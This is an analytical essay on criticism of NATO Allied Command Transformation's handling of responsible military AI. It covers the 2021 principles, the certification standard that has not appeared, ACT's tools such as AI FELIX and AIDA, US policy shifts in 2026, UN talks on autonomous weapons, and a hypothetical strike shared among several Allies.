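# Criticism of NATO Allied Command Transformation's approach to responsible military AI

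## What Allied Command Transformation does and who sets NATO's AI rules

Allied Command Transformation (ACT) is the NATO command that prepares the alliance for future wars. From its headquarters in Norfolk, Virginia, it develops new concepts, training and capabilities, and since 2019 it has built and tested AI tools for NATO's own staff. In October 2021 NATO's member states, known as Allies, adopted six Principles of Responsible Use for military AI. Under these principles, AI must be lawful, reliable, explainable and traceable, and governable, which means that people can switch it off if it misbehaves. People must also remain responsible and accountable for it, and must take steps to reduce unintended bias. Critics call the principles vague and unenforceable. They also fault NATO for adopting AI slowly and for leaving its members to set policy on lethal autonomous weapons, which, once activated,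 select and attack targets without further human action. Only some of these complaints concern ACT's own decisions, because ACT cannot make policy for the Allies and does not control any country's weapons.

### Two commands and 32 national forces

NATO has two strategic commands. Allied Command Operations plans and executes all NATO military operations, and the Supreme Allied Commander Europe leads it from headquarters near Mons, Belgium. The other is Allied Command Transformation (ACT), whose mission is "strategic warfare development", in the words of the Joint Warfare Centre, a NATO training centre in Stavanger, Norway.

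ACT dates from 2003, when it replaced Allied Command Atlantic, a Cold War command that guarded the sea lanes from North America. According to the command's own history, an American officer led it at first while also heading the US Joint Forces Command (NATO Allied Command Transformation). French officers have held the post since 2009, the year France rejoined NATO's command structure. The commander answers to the Military Committee, NATO's highest military authority (NATO, *Supreme Allied Commander Transformation (SACT)*, 2024). Admiral Pierre Vandier held the post when NATO's deputy secretary general visited Norfolk in November 2026 (NATO, 2026).

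Both commands belong to the NATO Enterprise, which comprises about fifty of NATO's own commands, agencies, schools and headquarters. The Enterprise does not include the Allies' armed forces, which belong to 32 governments. These governments assign units to NATO for particular plans or operations and keep their own procurement offices, military lawyers and rules on AI.

Objections to NATO's purchase of the Maven Smart System, or to its use in operations, concern parts of NATO other than Allied Command Transformation (ACT). Maven is a platform from the American company Palantir that gathers and tags military data so that commanders can share it. IR-IA's *NATO to modernize warfighting capabilities with advanced AI-enabled system* reports that the NATO Communications and Information Agency bought it for Allied Command Operations. Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle*, from November 2026, says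 the officer in charge of the rollout comes from the operational headquarters in Belgium and directs what the article calls NATO's "digital lethality branch". Everyone in Allied Command Operations can now use Maven, and NATO expects to extend it to the whole Enterprise. ACT has a much smaller known role, which is to work with two training centres on governance for the use of Maven in exercises.

### How the Allies agree policy, and who applies it

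NATO makes policy by consensus, without voting. As NATO (2023) describes it, the Allies consult until they reach a decision that all of them can accept, and this rule applies in every committee. Each Ally therefore has a veto. Final decisions rest with the North Atlantic Council, where every Ally has a seat, and NATO treats the political and military bodies below the Council as its advisers. *To Protect the Pledge*, an article in Columbia University's *Journal of International Affairs*, describes the "silence procedure" for tacit agreement, under which a proposal passes if no Ally raises a concern within a set time.

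A single government can block stricter wording on AI, which probably helps explain why the agreed texts are so general, but it cannot repeal what all 32 have accepted. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), a brief from the International Centre for Defence and Security (ICDS) in Estonia, argues that the second Trump administration "cast aside many of the concerns that underpinned NATO's AI Strategy" as it competed with China. The principles remain NATO policy, but that doesn't show how much weight Washington now gives them.

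Once the Allies have agreed a policy, the Data and AI Review Board helps to put it into practice. Each Ally nominates one member, who may come from government, universities, industry or civil society, with expertise in anything from computer science to law or philosophy. Under its founding terms, which NATO has published, the board is meant to build trust, turn the principles into usable standards and tools, and give the Allies a place to compare practice. It must not "raise unnecessary barriers to adopting AI at the speed of relevance", so it has had to consider the pace of adoption as well as its safety from the start.

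Inside the NATO Enterprise, the people in charge of AI projects must periodically assess their own work against the principles, and they will have to comply with the board's certification standard once it exists. National governments can choose whether to use the same material.

ACT has a larger role in NATO's AI rules than its place in the hierarchy suggests. It co-chairs the board with NATO's Assistant Secretary General for Innovation, Hybrid, and Cyber, according to *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence* (2025), ACT's overview of its AI work. ACT writes that the board "oversees the responsible use of AI across the Alliance". That is much broader than the task the defence ministers announced in 2022, which covered the NATO Enterprise, and it is hard to reconcile with terms that leave the Allies free to ignore the board's advice. ACT also builds AI tools while helping to lead the body that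 guides their responsible use, which gives the board practical knowledge but means its scrutiny is hardly independent.

Each Ally decides what its forces buy and use, but NATO can press Allies on these decisions. It assigns them capability targets through its defence planning process, and at the July 2026 summit in Ankara the Allies said they would "aim to grow" the share of new technology in their armed forces. However, the Innovation Scale-Up Package that NATO (2026) published at that summit leaves contracting to the Allies. ACT appears only in the package's footnotes, as one of several bodies that run innovation activities.

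NATO's *Alliance Digital Strategy* (2026) directs NATO's own bodies but only advises the Allies, unless an Ally joins one of the shared networks that NATO sets up for political and military consultation or for operations it leads. The framework then becomes mandatory to ensure interoperability, meaning that different countries' systems can exchange data and work together. This requirement is unlikely to create binding AI rules. The strategy names adherence to principles of responsible use among the alliance's general priorities, but its section on data and AI calls for faster and wider use of AI in NATO's digital services "with consideration for" the principles, a phrase too loose to hold an Ally to anything specific.

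### The AI policy since 2021

The Allies' first AI strategy, of October 2021, aimed to encourage responsible use and to speed up adoption, two goals that have been in some tension ever since. In it, the Allies and NATO committed to the six principles. NATO calls these a "baseline for Allies" and notes that some Allies already had principles of their own.

On 13 October 2022, defence ministers set up the Review Board and made the certification standard its first task. NATO reported that at the same meeting the ministers approved its first implementation plan for autonomy, which includes uncrewed and self-directing systems.

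The Allies revised the AI strategy in July 2024, largely because generative AI had spread quickly. They kept the six principles unchanged. According to the summary NATO released, they expanded the strategy's intended results to include more AI projects within the NATO Enterprise, measurable steps to bring AI into the Allies' own capabilities through defence planning, and the beginnings of an alliance-wide system for testing AI and checking that it works as intended.

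No later document has replaced that strategy, although several touch on AI. In February 2025 the Council approved a data strategy as part of a sharing framework that, according to NATO, leaves the Allies in control of their data. At the 2025 summit in The Hague the Allies agreed NATO's *Rapid Adoption Action Plan*, under which they aim to find, test and adopt new technology within 24 months in most cases. The digital strategy of January 2026 relies on the existing principles and adds none. The first measures of progress that NATO lists in it include gains in operational effectiveness from AI, but none tracks adherence to the principles.

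The Ankara summit did not change NATO's AI rules either. In NATO's *The Ankara Summit Declaration* (2026), the heads of state and government said they were "adopting powerful AI models" but did not mention responsible use. The list of main decisions from NATO (2026) covers procurement, industry, drones and fuel supply, and includes no new AI strategy. As of early December 2026, the governing texts are therefore the revised 2024 strategy and the 2021 principles.

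### AI FELIX and AIDA

ACT's best-documented AI tool, AI FELIX, handles office paperwork. All formal correspondence that reaches a NATO headquarters passes through a function called the Command Read Board, where staff log each document, label it by author, classification and subject, and send it to the right team. According to ACT's *Artificial Intelligence Front End Learning Information Execution (AI FELIX)* (2023), several people at the Norfolk headquarters spent ten hours a day on hundreds of pages of this material. AI FELIX labels and routes the documents automatically, using fixed rules and machine learning from tens of thousands of earlier documents.

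Purton, one of its creators, told the Joint Warfare Centre (2025) that the project at first struggled to interest ACT's leaders because it was so modest. "The proposal wasn't about winning wars or delivering new wonder weapons," Purton said. ACT made a prototype in 2019 and in 2023 brought in the technology contractor CGI, which says the correspondence module was running at 27 locations by autumn 2024.

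ACT reports an 80% cut in processing time. CGI reports on its French-language page that each document takes 27 seconds, down from five to ten minutes, which would be a cut of more than 90%. The two figures may measure different things, such as the whole workflow and the software's share of it, but neither organisation explains its method. There is also no firm count of users. ACT "expected" the tool to support over 20,000 people, and CGI's figure of 30,000 is how many users the system could grow to support.

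The safeguards CGI describes are about security. AI FELIX runs on NATO's own premises, at the NATO Secret level, with no internet connection. This protects documents from outsiders but doesn't prevent or correct wrong labels, which could send a message to the wrong office or leave it unread. ACT wants the tool to work with "minimal human input" and says it labels documents better than people do, but gives no error rate.

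AIDA, short for Artificial Intelligence Digital Assistant, is a chatbot on NATO's classified network that answers staff officers' questions in ordinary language and cites the documents it used. It relies on retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of files and a language model writes an answer from the passages found. AIDA's collection contains hundreds of thousands of files at several levels of classification. ACT says this method ensures "accuracy and traceability". Traceability is easier to accept, since officers can open the cited documents. A language model can still misread a genuine source, so the safeguard depends on officers comparing the answer with the source. ACT's 2025 overview gave no user numbers for AIDA. It described plans for AIDA to draft documents and, later, for each staff officer to have a team of AI agents that would do research, write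 briefings and coordinate feedback.

Much of ACT's other published AI work is similar staff support. One tool, AI CLAIRE, searches NATO's standards and doctrine by meaning instead of by keyword. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *AI in Audacious Training* (2026) describes another project, which uses AI to help prepare large exercises. ACT conceived the project and handed it to the Joint Warfare Centre in January 2026.

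Some of ACT's work is closer to the use of force. ACT is leading an update of NATO's intelligence systems that will include object recognition in imagery, and it is developing software that monitors command systems and open sources around the clock for early signs of a threat. Neither is a weapon, but object recognition can inform a decision to attack in a way that a mail sorter cannot, so the principles would matter more there. In its 2025 overview, ACT expressly promised compliance with the principles for only one group of projects, the wargaming projects in which language models play the opposing sides and advise the players.

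### Three groups of critics

Lawyers and scholars argue that the principles are too vague to guide conduct and create no enforceable duty. Disarmament campaigners want binding international limits on autonomous weapons and object that NATO leaves the question to individual states. Defence analysts mostly complain about pace. CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis in Washington, sees "a large gap" between what NATO says it will do and how quickly it acts, while ICDS finds adoption uneven across the European Allies.

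The lawyers' complaint about the text should be directed at the 32 governments that agreed it. ACT can apply the principles well or badly in its own projects, but it cannot make them binding on a national army. ACT has even less responsibility for what the campaigners criticise, because national governments set weapons policy and ACT has no authority to accept or refuse a treaty. The analysts' complaint applies partly to ACT, which had a working prototype of AI FELIX years before most of NATO's headquarters could use it, but ACT does not control national budgets or purchasing rules.

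ACT is responsible for the quality of the tools it builds, the evidence it publishes about them, and how candidly its project leaders assess their own work. It also shares responsibility for the output of the Review Board, which it co-chairs.

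## Whether the six principles bind anyone and what they require

Critics often call NATO's principles both vague and non-binding, which are separate faults with separate remedies. A rule can be binding even when its wording is vague. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a central treaty of the law of armed conflict, obliges its parties to take "constant care" to spare civilians but doesn't define the phrase. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the US Senate's version of the annual defence bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it does not explain what those levels are. Other commitments are precise but voluntary, such as the Allies' aim of adopting most new technology within 24 months. Detailed standards would make NATO's principles less vague, but they would bind an Ally only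 if a treaty, a national law or an order from its own government required it to follow them.

### What the principles ask for

NATO's October 2021 text applies the same six principles to every kind of AI, from mail sorters to targeting aids. *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law* (Liivoja, 2025) compares them with international law and with similar lists from the United States, the United Kingdom, Singapore and several international processes. Liivoja, a law professor at the University of Queensland, finds that some of the principles have real legal content and others go well beyond the law.

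Lawfulness is the firmest of the six principles. The Allies commit to developing and using AI in accordance with national and international law, including humanitarian law and human rights law "as applicable". States can interpret that qualifier differently because they disagree about how far human rights law covers their forces in combat abroad. Defenders of the principles can fairly reply that the law already binds the Allies, whatever NATO writes about AI. But that reply applies much less to the other five principles, and the 32 Allies don't all have the same treaty obligations. The United States and Türkiye have never joined Additional Protocol I, although customary law binds them too.

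Under the principle of responsibility and accountability, the Allies promise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and "clear human responsibility". Liivoja points out that such wording covers both how closely people must be involved while a system is in use and who answers for the results, neither of which NATO defines. Liivoja writes that phrases like "appropriate levels of judgment and care" seem to "raise as many questions as they answer", but also suspects that nobody could write a more practical rule that held for all AI systems. The human involvement that the law requires depends on what the system can do and where it operates. This is probably the best defence of NATO's general wording, but it means the detail has to come from elsewhere.

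The principle of explainability and traceability calls for AI that is "appropriately understandable and transparent" but doesn't specify to whom. An engineer, a commander and a military court would need different explanations. The law of armed conflict has no general requirement of this kind. In Liivoja's example, soldiers can lawfully fire a rifle without studying wound ballistics. But anyone who plans an attack must understand a weapon's effects well enough to limit harm to civilians, so part of this principle follows from existing law.

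The reliability principle is more concrete. Every AI application needs an "explicit, well-defined" use, and its safety, security and robustness must be tested within that use for as long as it is in service. NATO sets no pass mark and accepts national certification procedures as well as its own.

Governability means that people can detect and avoid unintended consequences and can switch off a system that does not behave as intended. In adopting this principle, the Allies promised more than the law requires. Liivoja notes that no rule of armed conflict protects soldiers from their own side's fire, so a system prone to such accidents could be lawful and still fail to meet the principle. Governability also requires "appropriate human-machine interaction", which NATO again leaves undefined.

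The bias mitigation principle requires "proactive steps" to minimise unintended bias but does not require that they succeed. Elsewhere in the strategy, NATO explains the aim in terms of personal traits such as gender and ethnicity.

Liivoja also argues that lists like NATO's can blur the difference between a legal duty, a means of fulfilling one and mere good practice. Traceability, for instance, may not be strictly required by any rule of international law, though it would help investigators after an accident. Liivoja further objects that none of the lists includes predictability, even though the International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed it as a way to tell acceptable autonomous weapons from unacceptable ones. Liivoja is writing for states negotiating new rules on weapons, but these criticisms matter just as much to anyone trying to use NATO's text.

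### An invented example: searching aerial images

In an invented example, a NATO headquarters uses a tool to search 10,000 aerial images for military vehicles, which appear in 200 of them. The tool finds 190 of those 200 (95%) and wrongly flags 98 of the other 9,800 (1%). Staff therefore receive 288 alerts, about a third of which are wrong. A supplier could still truthfully advertise the tool as 98.9% accurate, because it sorts 9,892 of the 10,000 images correctly.

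The lawfulness principle doesn't settle whether this is acceptable, since the law sets no maximum error rate for image searches. Legality depends on how people use the alerts. If an analyst examines each flagged image before anyone acts, the 98 false alerts mostly waste time. A unit that attacked based on the alerts alone could hardly claim to be directing its attacks only at lawful targets.

The responsibility principle implies that someone must answer for the decision to use the tool, but it doesn't specify who chooses the acceptable error rate or how long an analyst should spend on each image. Explainability is a good reason to tell analysts that a third of the alerts are wrong, because the 98.9% figure would badly mislead them. But the phrase "appropriately understandable" doesn't settle which of the two figures they must see.

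The reliability principle helps most, because testing would reveal the error rate and could show how it changes from place to place. In a quieter area, where only 20 of 10,000 images show a military vehicle, the same tool would find 19 of them and wrongly flag about 100 other images. About 84% of its alerts would be wrong, even though the software hadn't changed. The developer would have to test the tool again for that area if the defined use included the terrain and the likely number of vehicles, but might see no need to if it was only "searching aerial images". NATO's text doesn't specify how narrow the definition must be.

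The governability principle would let staff turn the tool off if it showed "unintended behaviour", but false alerts at a rate already known from testing are arguably not unintended. The bias mitigation principle might apply if the tool kept mistaking one region's farm trucks for army trucks, but even then it would require only an attempt to reduce the problem.

The principles therefore raise useful questions about the tool but don't settle whether it is acceptable. A single error limit for all military AI would be no better, because an error rate that is tolerable in a first search of images would be unacceptable in choosing targets. A standard written for one type of use could set a sensible limit. Such a standard would matter particularly to Allied Command Transformation (ACT), which is leading the work to add object recognition to NATO's intelligence systems.

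### The certification standard due in 2023

NATO officials accepted early on that principles were not enough. In December 2021, David van Weel, then NATO's assistant secretary general for emerging security challenges, said, "Principles are nice, but they need to be verifiable as well." Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that he wanted test centres alongside universities, where Allies could check military AI against common protocols. He also cautioned against regulating so heavily that the Allies could not defend themselves within their own rules.

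The Data and AI Review Board began work on 7 February 2023 on a certification standard meant to make the principles checkable. NATO (2023) said the standard would translate the principles into "concrete checks and balances", notably for governability, traceability and reliability, and would be finished by the end of that year. On 28 November, van Weel still expected the board to meet that deadline, according to C4ISRNET.

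NATO later described the board's task more loosely. Nguyen (2024), in a May slide presentation from NATO headquarters titled *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO*, said it was to produce standards, assessments, toolkits and best practices. The slides' list of NATO milestones included the board's creation but no finished standard.

The revised strategy that NATO summarised in July 2024 calls for "a growing range of standards, assessment templates, review processes" and other tools. It doesn't mention the certification standard by name, but it says NATO needs a better understanding of the organisations that can accredit and certify AI, and should develop "a baseline recommendation of best practices". That is a more tentative aim than the one NATO announced in 2023.

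The toolkits do not appear to be a formal replacement, since NATO lists them alongside a standard still to be issued. No public version of the standard can be found.

NATO's wording on testing became firmer over the same period. In 2021 it said national test centres "could" support its AI work, and in 2024 it said it "will" use centres affiliated with the Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA), its programme for developing new defence technology. Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) judged the new passage much more detailed and directive. NATO also wants testing facilities to be able to determine whether an AI application complies with the principles. A centre could easily measure the false alerts from the invented image tool, but without a standard it would have no agreed limit to compare them with.

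This problem isn't limited to NATO. Romansky (2025), in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence*, describes a worldwide "chasm" between high-level principles for military AI and the standards and enforcement needed to apply them. One reason Romansky gives is that some governments don't want to accept limits that their rivals haven't accepted.

### What legal force the principles have

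The Allies wrote in 2021 that they "commit" to the principles. This is stronger than a recommendation, but it is a political commitment, not a treaty. Liivoja classes NATO's list, like the others, as "legally non-binding guidance". NATO calls the principles a "baseline" and states that they do not affect or supersede existing national and international obligations. Agreeing to them therefore neither frees an Ally from its legal duties nor creates new ones.

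The published summaries of NATO's 2021 AI strategy and its 2024 revision contain no duty to report to other Allies, no outside audit and no penalty, though the full versions may contain more. NATO promises "appropriate" risk or impact assessments before it deploys its own systems, including ACT's tools, but the regular checks after deployment are still self-assessments.

Shared wording can still be useful without legal force. NATO says that the principles are meant to give the Allies a coherent approach and make interoperability easier. In 2021, when NATO had 30 members, Van Weel argued that if all of them asked companies to meet the same standards, they could influence how companies develop AI. This is plausible for a supplier that sells to several Allies. But it works only if governments understand the wording in much the same way, and nothing in the principles obliges them to.

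### The change in US policy in 2026

NATO's six principles are voluntary and closely follow the five that the Pentagon adopted in 2020, so US policy is a hard test of them. Under President Biden, the Pentagon also produced online guides to responsible AI, and Breaking Defense reported in 2024 that versions for other users, including foreign allies, had been released or were being prepared. The International Centre for Defence and Security (ICDS) charges that the United States has since "cast aside many of the concerns" behind NATO's AI strategy. It cites two American documents from 2026, which support the charge to different degrees.

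The Pentagon's AI strategy of 9 January supports the charge well. In it, the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon, tells staff that moving too slowly is a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". The strategy lists testing and certification among the areas with "blockers" to remove, and creates a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. Defense One (2026) reported that "responsible AI" and ethics were among the blockers. The strategy is less explicit, but it redefines responsible AI to mean models without "ideological 'tuning'" and without suppliers' limits on lawful military use, and orders officials to bring all existing AI guidance into line.

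New contracts must allow "any lawful use" of a supplier's AI. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon took "unprecedented coercive actions" against the AI company Anthropic in February and March. Anthropic had refused to drop contract safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance.

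The other document, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, retains more of what the Allies agreed. It requires AI to be lawful, reliable and controllable, orders rigorous testing and keeps commanders accountable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which is close to NATO's governability. But it has no equivalent of explainability and traceability, and the bias it prohibits is "ideological bias", which is a different concern from NATO's. The American privacy group EPIC said in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law.

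The memorandum also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. According to the Department of War's summary, the 2023 version requires AI in these systems to be consistent with the Pentagon's own ethical principles. American commanders must obey the directive, so changing it could have more practical effect than anything in NATO's text.

ICDS is right that Washington now puts speed first, though "cast aside" is too strong for a memorandum that still requires reliability, control and accountability. It would be hard to show that either document breaches NATO's principles. Waiving a test seems to conflict with the promise to test AI throughout its life, but that promise allows for national procedures, which the United States can rewrite. The two criticisms reinforce each other here, because the vague wording makes a departure hard to prove, and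 even if an Ally proved one, the published texts contain no procedure for acting on it. Those texts also did not oblige Washington to consult the other 31 governments first.

The White House memorandum directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, and it limits any exception to one year. NATO's six principles contain no comparable provision.

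European governments have the most immediate reason for concern because, according to ICDS, they had assumed that the AI-enabled weapons they buy from the United States would keep complying with the agreed principles. If they still want that assurance, they will have to test the weapons themselves or write the requirement into their contracts. ACT had no part in the change. The two documents direct American agencies, and NATO's principles still apply to the tools ACT builds.

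### How the UK reports on its own military AI

A government can make voluntary principles compulsory for its own staff. The UK has done so with five AI ethics principles that its defence ministry published in 2022. A 2024 ministry directive requires each part of the defence organisation to submit annual statements of AI ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence. Senior officers in 17 bodies, including the Army, the Royal Navy and the nuclear weapons maker AWE, are responsible for the statements.

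The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) summarises the results for the public. The ministry says its work on responsible AI is at "a formative stage". The biggest problem across all the statements was a shortage of suitably qualified and experienced staff. Over half of the bodies had introduced ethics guidance and training, but the ministry was still working out how to turn general policy into instructions for particular uses. Some bodies complained of inconsistent contract terms with suppliers.

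The ministry wrote the report itself, and the senior officers do not test or certify AI systems. An ethics panel with outside members had met ten times, but it advises and challenges the ministry rather than auditing it. The report gives no test results, error rates or accidents for any named system. The ministry concludes that "the level of governance matches the level of AI activity" but publishes no figures that would let anyone check. If the British Army used the invented image tool, readers would not learn from the report that a third of the tool's alerts were wrong, or whether anyone had judged that acceptable. They would at least learn that a senior officer had to keep evidence on how the Army governs its AI, which is more than NATO's principles require of any Ally.

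## How NATO leaves autonomous weapons to states, and what campaigners want instead

The Allies have a separate plan for autonomy, but it leaves UN talks in Geneva to decide how much control people must keep over a weapon that selects its own targets. Russia and the United States can each block an agreement there. In the meantime, each Ally sets its own rule, and forces that follow different rules may share the same sensors and weapons.

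### What the autonomy plan leaves open

In the public summary of its 2022 Autonomy Implementation Plan, NATO applies the six Principles of Responsible Use to all autonomous systems that rely on AI. The Allies aim to reach a "shared understanding and characterisation" of such systems, operate linked systems from several countries at different levels of autonomy, and experiment with them regularly in exercises.

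NATO promises to align with the guiding principles on lethal autonomous weapons that states endorsed in 2019 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Those principles affirm that international humanitarian law applies fully to every weapon and that the CCW is an appropriate place to deal with autonomous ones. They keep people responsible for decisions to use weapons but don't specify how much control this requires. NATO's summary doesn't mention human control or human judgement. An Ally that makes an officer approve every strike can comply with the plan, and so, it seems, can an Ally that lets a drone hunt for tanks by itself inside a marked area.

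NATO describes its work on the six principles as "complementary" to whatever states agree in the CCW, so the plan does not prevent the Allies from adopting a stricter common standard. The 32 governments would make that decision, not Allied Command Transformation (ACT).

### How one country can stop a treaty

The CCW has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block what all the others want (Associated Press, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Human Rights Watch (2024) complained that "a handful of major military powers" had repeatedly used this rule to prevent treaty negotiations. In November 2023 the parties agreed only to formulate "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would be a treaty or something weaker.

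States agreed a UN text on lethal autonomous weapons in early September 2026, with the Netherlands, a NATO member, in the chair, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). On the last day of the talks, American and Russian diplomats revised the draft behind closed doors for nearly 15 hours, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Washington Post. They removed a requirement for people to review AI-identified targets before an attack, and another for autonomous weapons to operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner. Human Rights Watch said the text also lost its references to explainability and traceability. The agreed text still treats human control and judgement as necessary for complying with international law.

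NATO's principles include reliability, explainability and traceability. If the Post's account is right, the United States helped to delete from a UN text some of the commitments it had accepted in NATO five years earlier. That doesn't break a promise to the Allies, because NATO's principles don't oblige anyone to promote them elsewhere, and a government may accept a voluntary commitment among allies that it would refuse as the basis of a treaty. But it undermines the idea that the CCW will fill the gaps in NATO's text, since on these points the CCW text now sets a lower standard than NATO's.

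The CCW's Seventh Review Conference ran from 16 to 21 November 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted treaty negotiations to begin by the end of the year. About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. The conference ended with a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028.

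In *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, Deen (2026) interviewed Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification at the International Atomic Energy Agency, about that wording. Rauf said states had avoided the word "negotiate" and dropped the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" at Russia's insistence. Russia also blocked the opening session in a dispute over the European Union's speaking rights, so delegates held the whole week's talks informally.

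The new mandate goes slightly further than the 2023 one because the parties are now supposed to produce an instrument rather than just elements of one, but they have not agreed that it will be binding. According to the Associated Press, UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu called the outcome a "significant achievement", while the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".

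If the CCW stalls again, governments that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere. Governments did this for cluster munitions through the Oslo Process, which produced a ban in 2008 without the consent of the largest military powers. Rauf thinks a similar attempt would depend on what happens in the next two years and on whether the treaty's supporters are willing to move the talks. Most Allies joined the cluster munitions ban, but the United States and Türkiye did not. The ban allows its members to fight alongside countries that haven't joined, so the Allies already have some experience of following different rules on the same weapon. This would be harder with autonomous weapons, because several countries may supply the parts of a single attack.

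### Where individual Allies stand

Belgium has been the most visible supporter within NATO of a treaty. Before the November conference, it joined Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama in proposing negotiations. It was also the only Ally among the 21 countries that first put forward the UN General Assembly's 2025 draft resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

That resolution went to the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and decides by vote, so no single government can block it. The committee adopted it on 6 November 2025 by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The resolution called on the CCW to complete the elements of an instrument with a view to future negotiations. In autumn 2026 support rose to 163 states, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163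 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

The totals don't show how each Ally voted. Even if Allies cast all 13 of the votes against and abstentions in 2025, the other 19 Allies either voted in favour or did not vote. A vote in favour also commits a government to little, because the resolution creates no legal duty and its supporters can still accept weaker wording in Geneva.

Critics often cite Germany as the Ally most opposed to American policy. *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question* (Oktenli, 2026) relies on Germany's 2021 coalition agreement, which rejected lethal autonomous weapons that operate entirely without human control and promised to seek an international ban. But the coalition that signed it collapsed in 2024, and another government took office in May 2025, so the agreement is weak evidence of what Germany would accept now.

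American policy is changing too. The January 2023 version of Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Oktenli notes that official US guidance describes this standard as deliberately flexible. Some of the procedures behind it are more concrete. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that they are meant to ensure that weapons work as intended, stay within geographical limits and allow people to terminate their use. He worried that a rushed revision could cut testing or human judgement and endanger allied forces as well as American ones.

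The revision was due by 3 September, and the White House wants the directive reviewed every year. The Pentagon had not released the new version by late September, according to IANS, and no report of its release had appeared by early December. Meanwhile, the Pentagon announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*).

Even the older German and American texts conflict less than they seem to. If a commander sends a drone to attack any tank it finds in a small, closed-off area during the next hour, the commander has chosen the place, the time and the type of target. The drone is therefore not operating entirely without human control, and the commander's decision might also count as an appropriate level of judgement. Both texts could permit the attack, but neither is precise enough for an Ally planning a joint operation to be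 sure that it does.

### Three Allies and one strike

Oktenli, writing in *The Defence Horizon Journal*, asks what happens when Allies with different rules take part in the same attack. Oktenli writes that forces have spread single strikes across several systems in the 2020 Nagorno-Karabakh war and since. For example, a decoy may draw out air defences for another autonomous system to destroy, while a follow-up attack waits for a person to confirm it. NATO's autonomy plan is meant to let Allies link their systems in this way.

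Oktenli then imagines three Allies on one network. One requires a person to authorise each engagement, another permits autonomous attack inside an approved area, and the third treats the same action as routine self-defence that needs no specific authorisation. These examples are illustrative and do not describe the documented doctrines of particular countries.

Suppose that, of three allies, only Ally A requires human approval for a strike. Its radar detects a missile launcher in an area where Ally B's commander has set up the network to allow attacks. Eight seconds later, Ally C's munition, already circling overhead, destroys the launcher. Ally A's radar made possible a strike that its own rules forbade, though B's and C's rules permitted it.

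The six principles don't resolve this. The strike may well be lawful, because A's approval requirement is stricter than the law of armed conflict. A full record of the data would make the strike traceable, and each country may be able to switch off its own equipment. The principle of responsibility requires "clear human responsibility" but doesn't specify whose. Oktenli identifies three parties who could plausibly be responsible: the state whose weapon struck, the state whose sensors supplied the data, and the commander who configured the network.

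International law answers the question more fully than Oktenli acknowledges. A state is responsible for what its own forces do, and a state that knowingly helps another to break the law can share responsibility. If the strike had been unlawful, suspicion would fall on C first. But the law doesn't help A if the strike was lawful. A's complaint would be that it took part in an attack its own government doesn't allow, and the Allies have no agreed way of preventing that.

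NATO has traditionally managed such differences through national caveats, which are limits governments put on what their forces may do in an operation. An officer from A could use one to refuse a task, but eight seconds would be too little time to do so. Oktenli similarly argues that NATO's targeting doctrine moves through phases built around a commander's decisions, while autonomous systems are designed to act faster than those phases allow. The commander's real decision comes earlier, when setting the area, the permitted targets and the hours of operation, so the Allies would have to settle their differences then.

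Oktenli therefore proposes that each participating state declare its rule beforehand in a form that software can read. The shared system would follow the most restrictive rule declared and record which rule it applied. The Allies would practice handling disagreements in exercises. In the example, C's munition would have to wait for a person to approve the strike.

This would protect A, and it would expose disagreements before a war instead of during one. But if a missile will hit a ship in 20 seconds and approval takes 30, following the strictest rule would mean losing the ship. The Allies could make an exception for incoming missiles, but then they would have to agree where self-defence ends, which is what they disagreed about in the first place.

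National rules also can't be neatly ranked from lenient to strict. One country might require human approval but allow attacks on many kinds of target, while another might allow autonomous attacks but only on vehicles. Neither is stricter overall, so the system would have to apply both limits, and the combination could be stricter than any Ally intended. Governments that wanted more freedom might then keep their best weapons off the shared network.

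A narrower version could apply each country's restrictions only to what that country contributes. A's radar data would carry a tag that allowed only human-approved strikes, while B and C could act on their own data under their own rules. The Allies would lose some of the benefit of sharing, but the most cautious Ally would not set the rules for every weapon on the network.

Under either version, the record of which rule applied would not determine who is accountable for the result, so the Allies would need to agree on that separately. ACT could help with the rehearsals through its training work, but only governments can declare the rules. Oktenli accepts that the problem "is not yet a live crisis", which gives governments some time.

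### What Stop Killer Robots asks for

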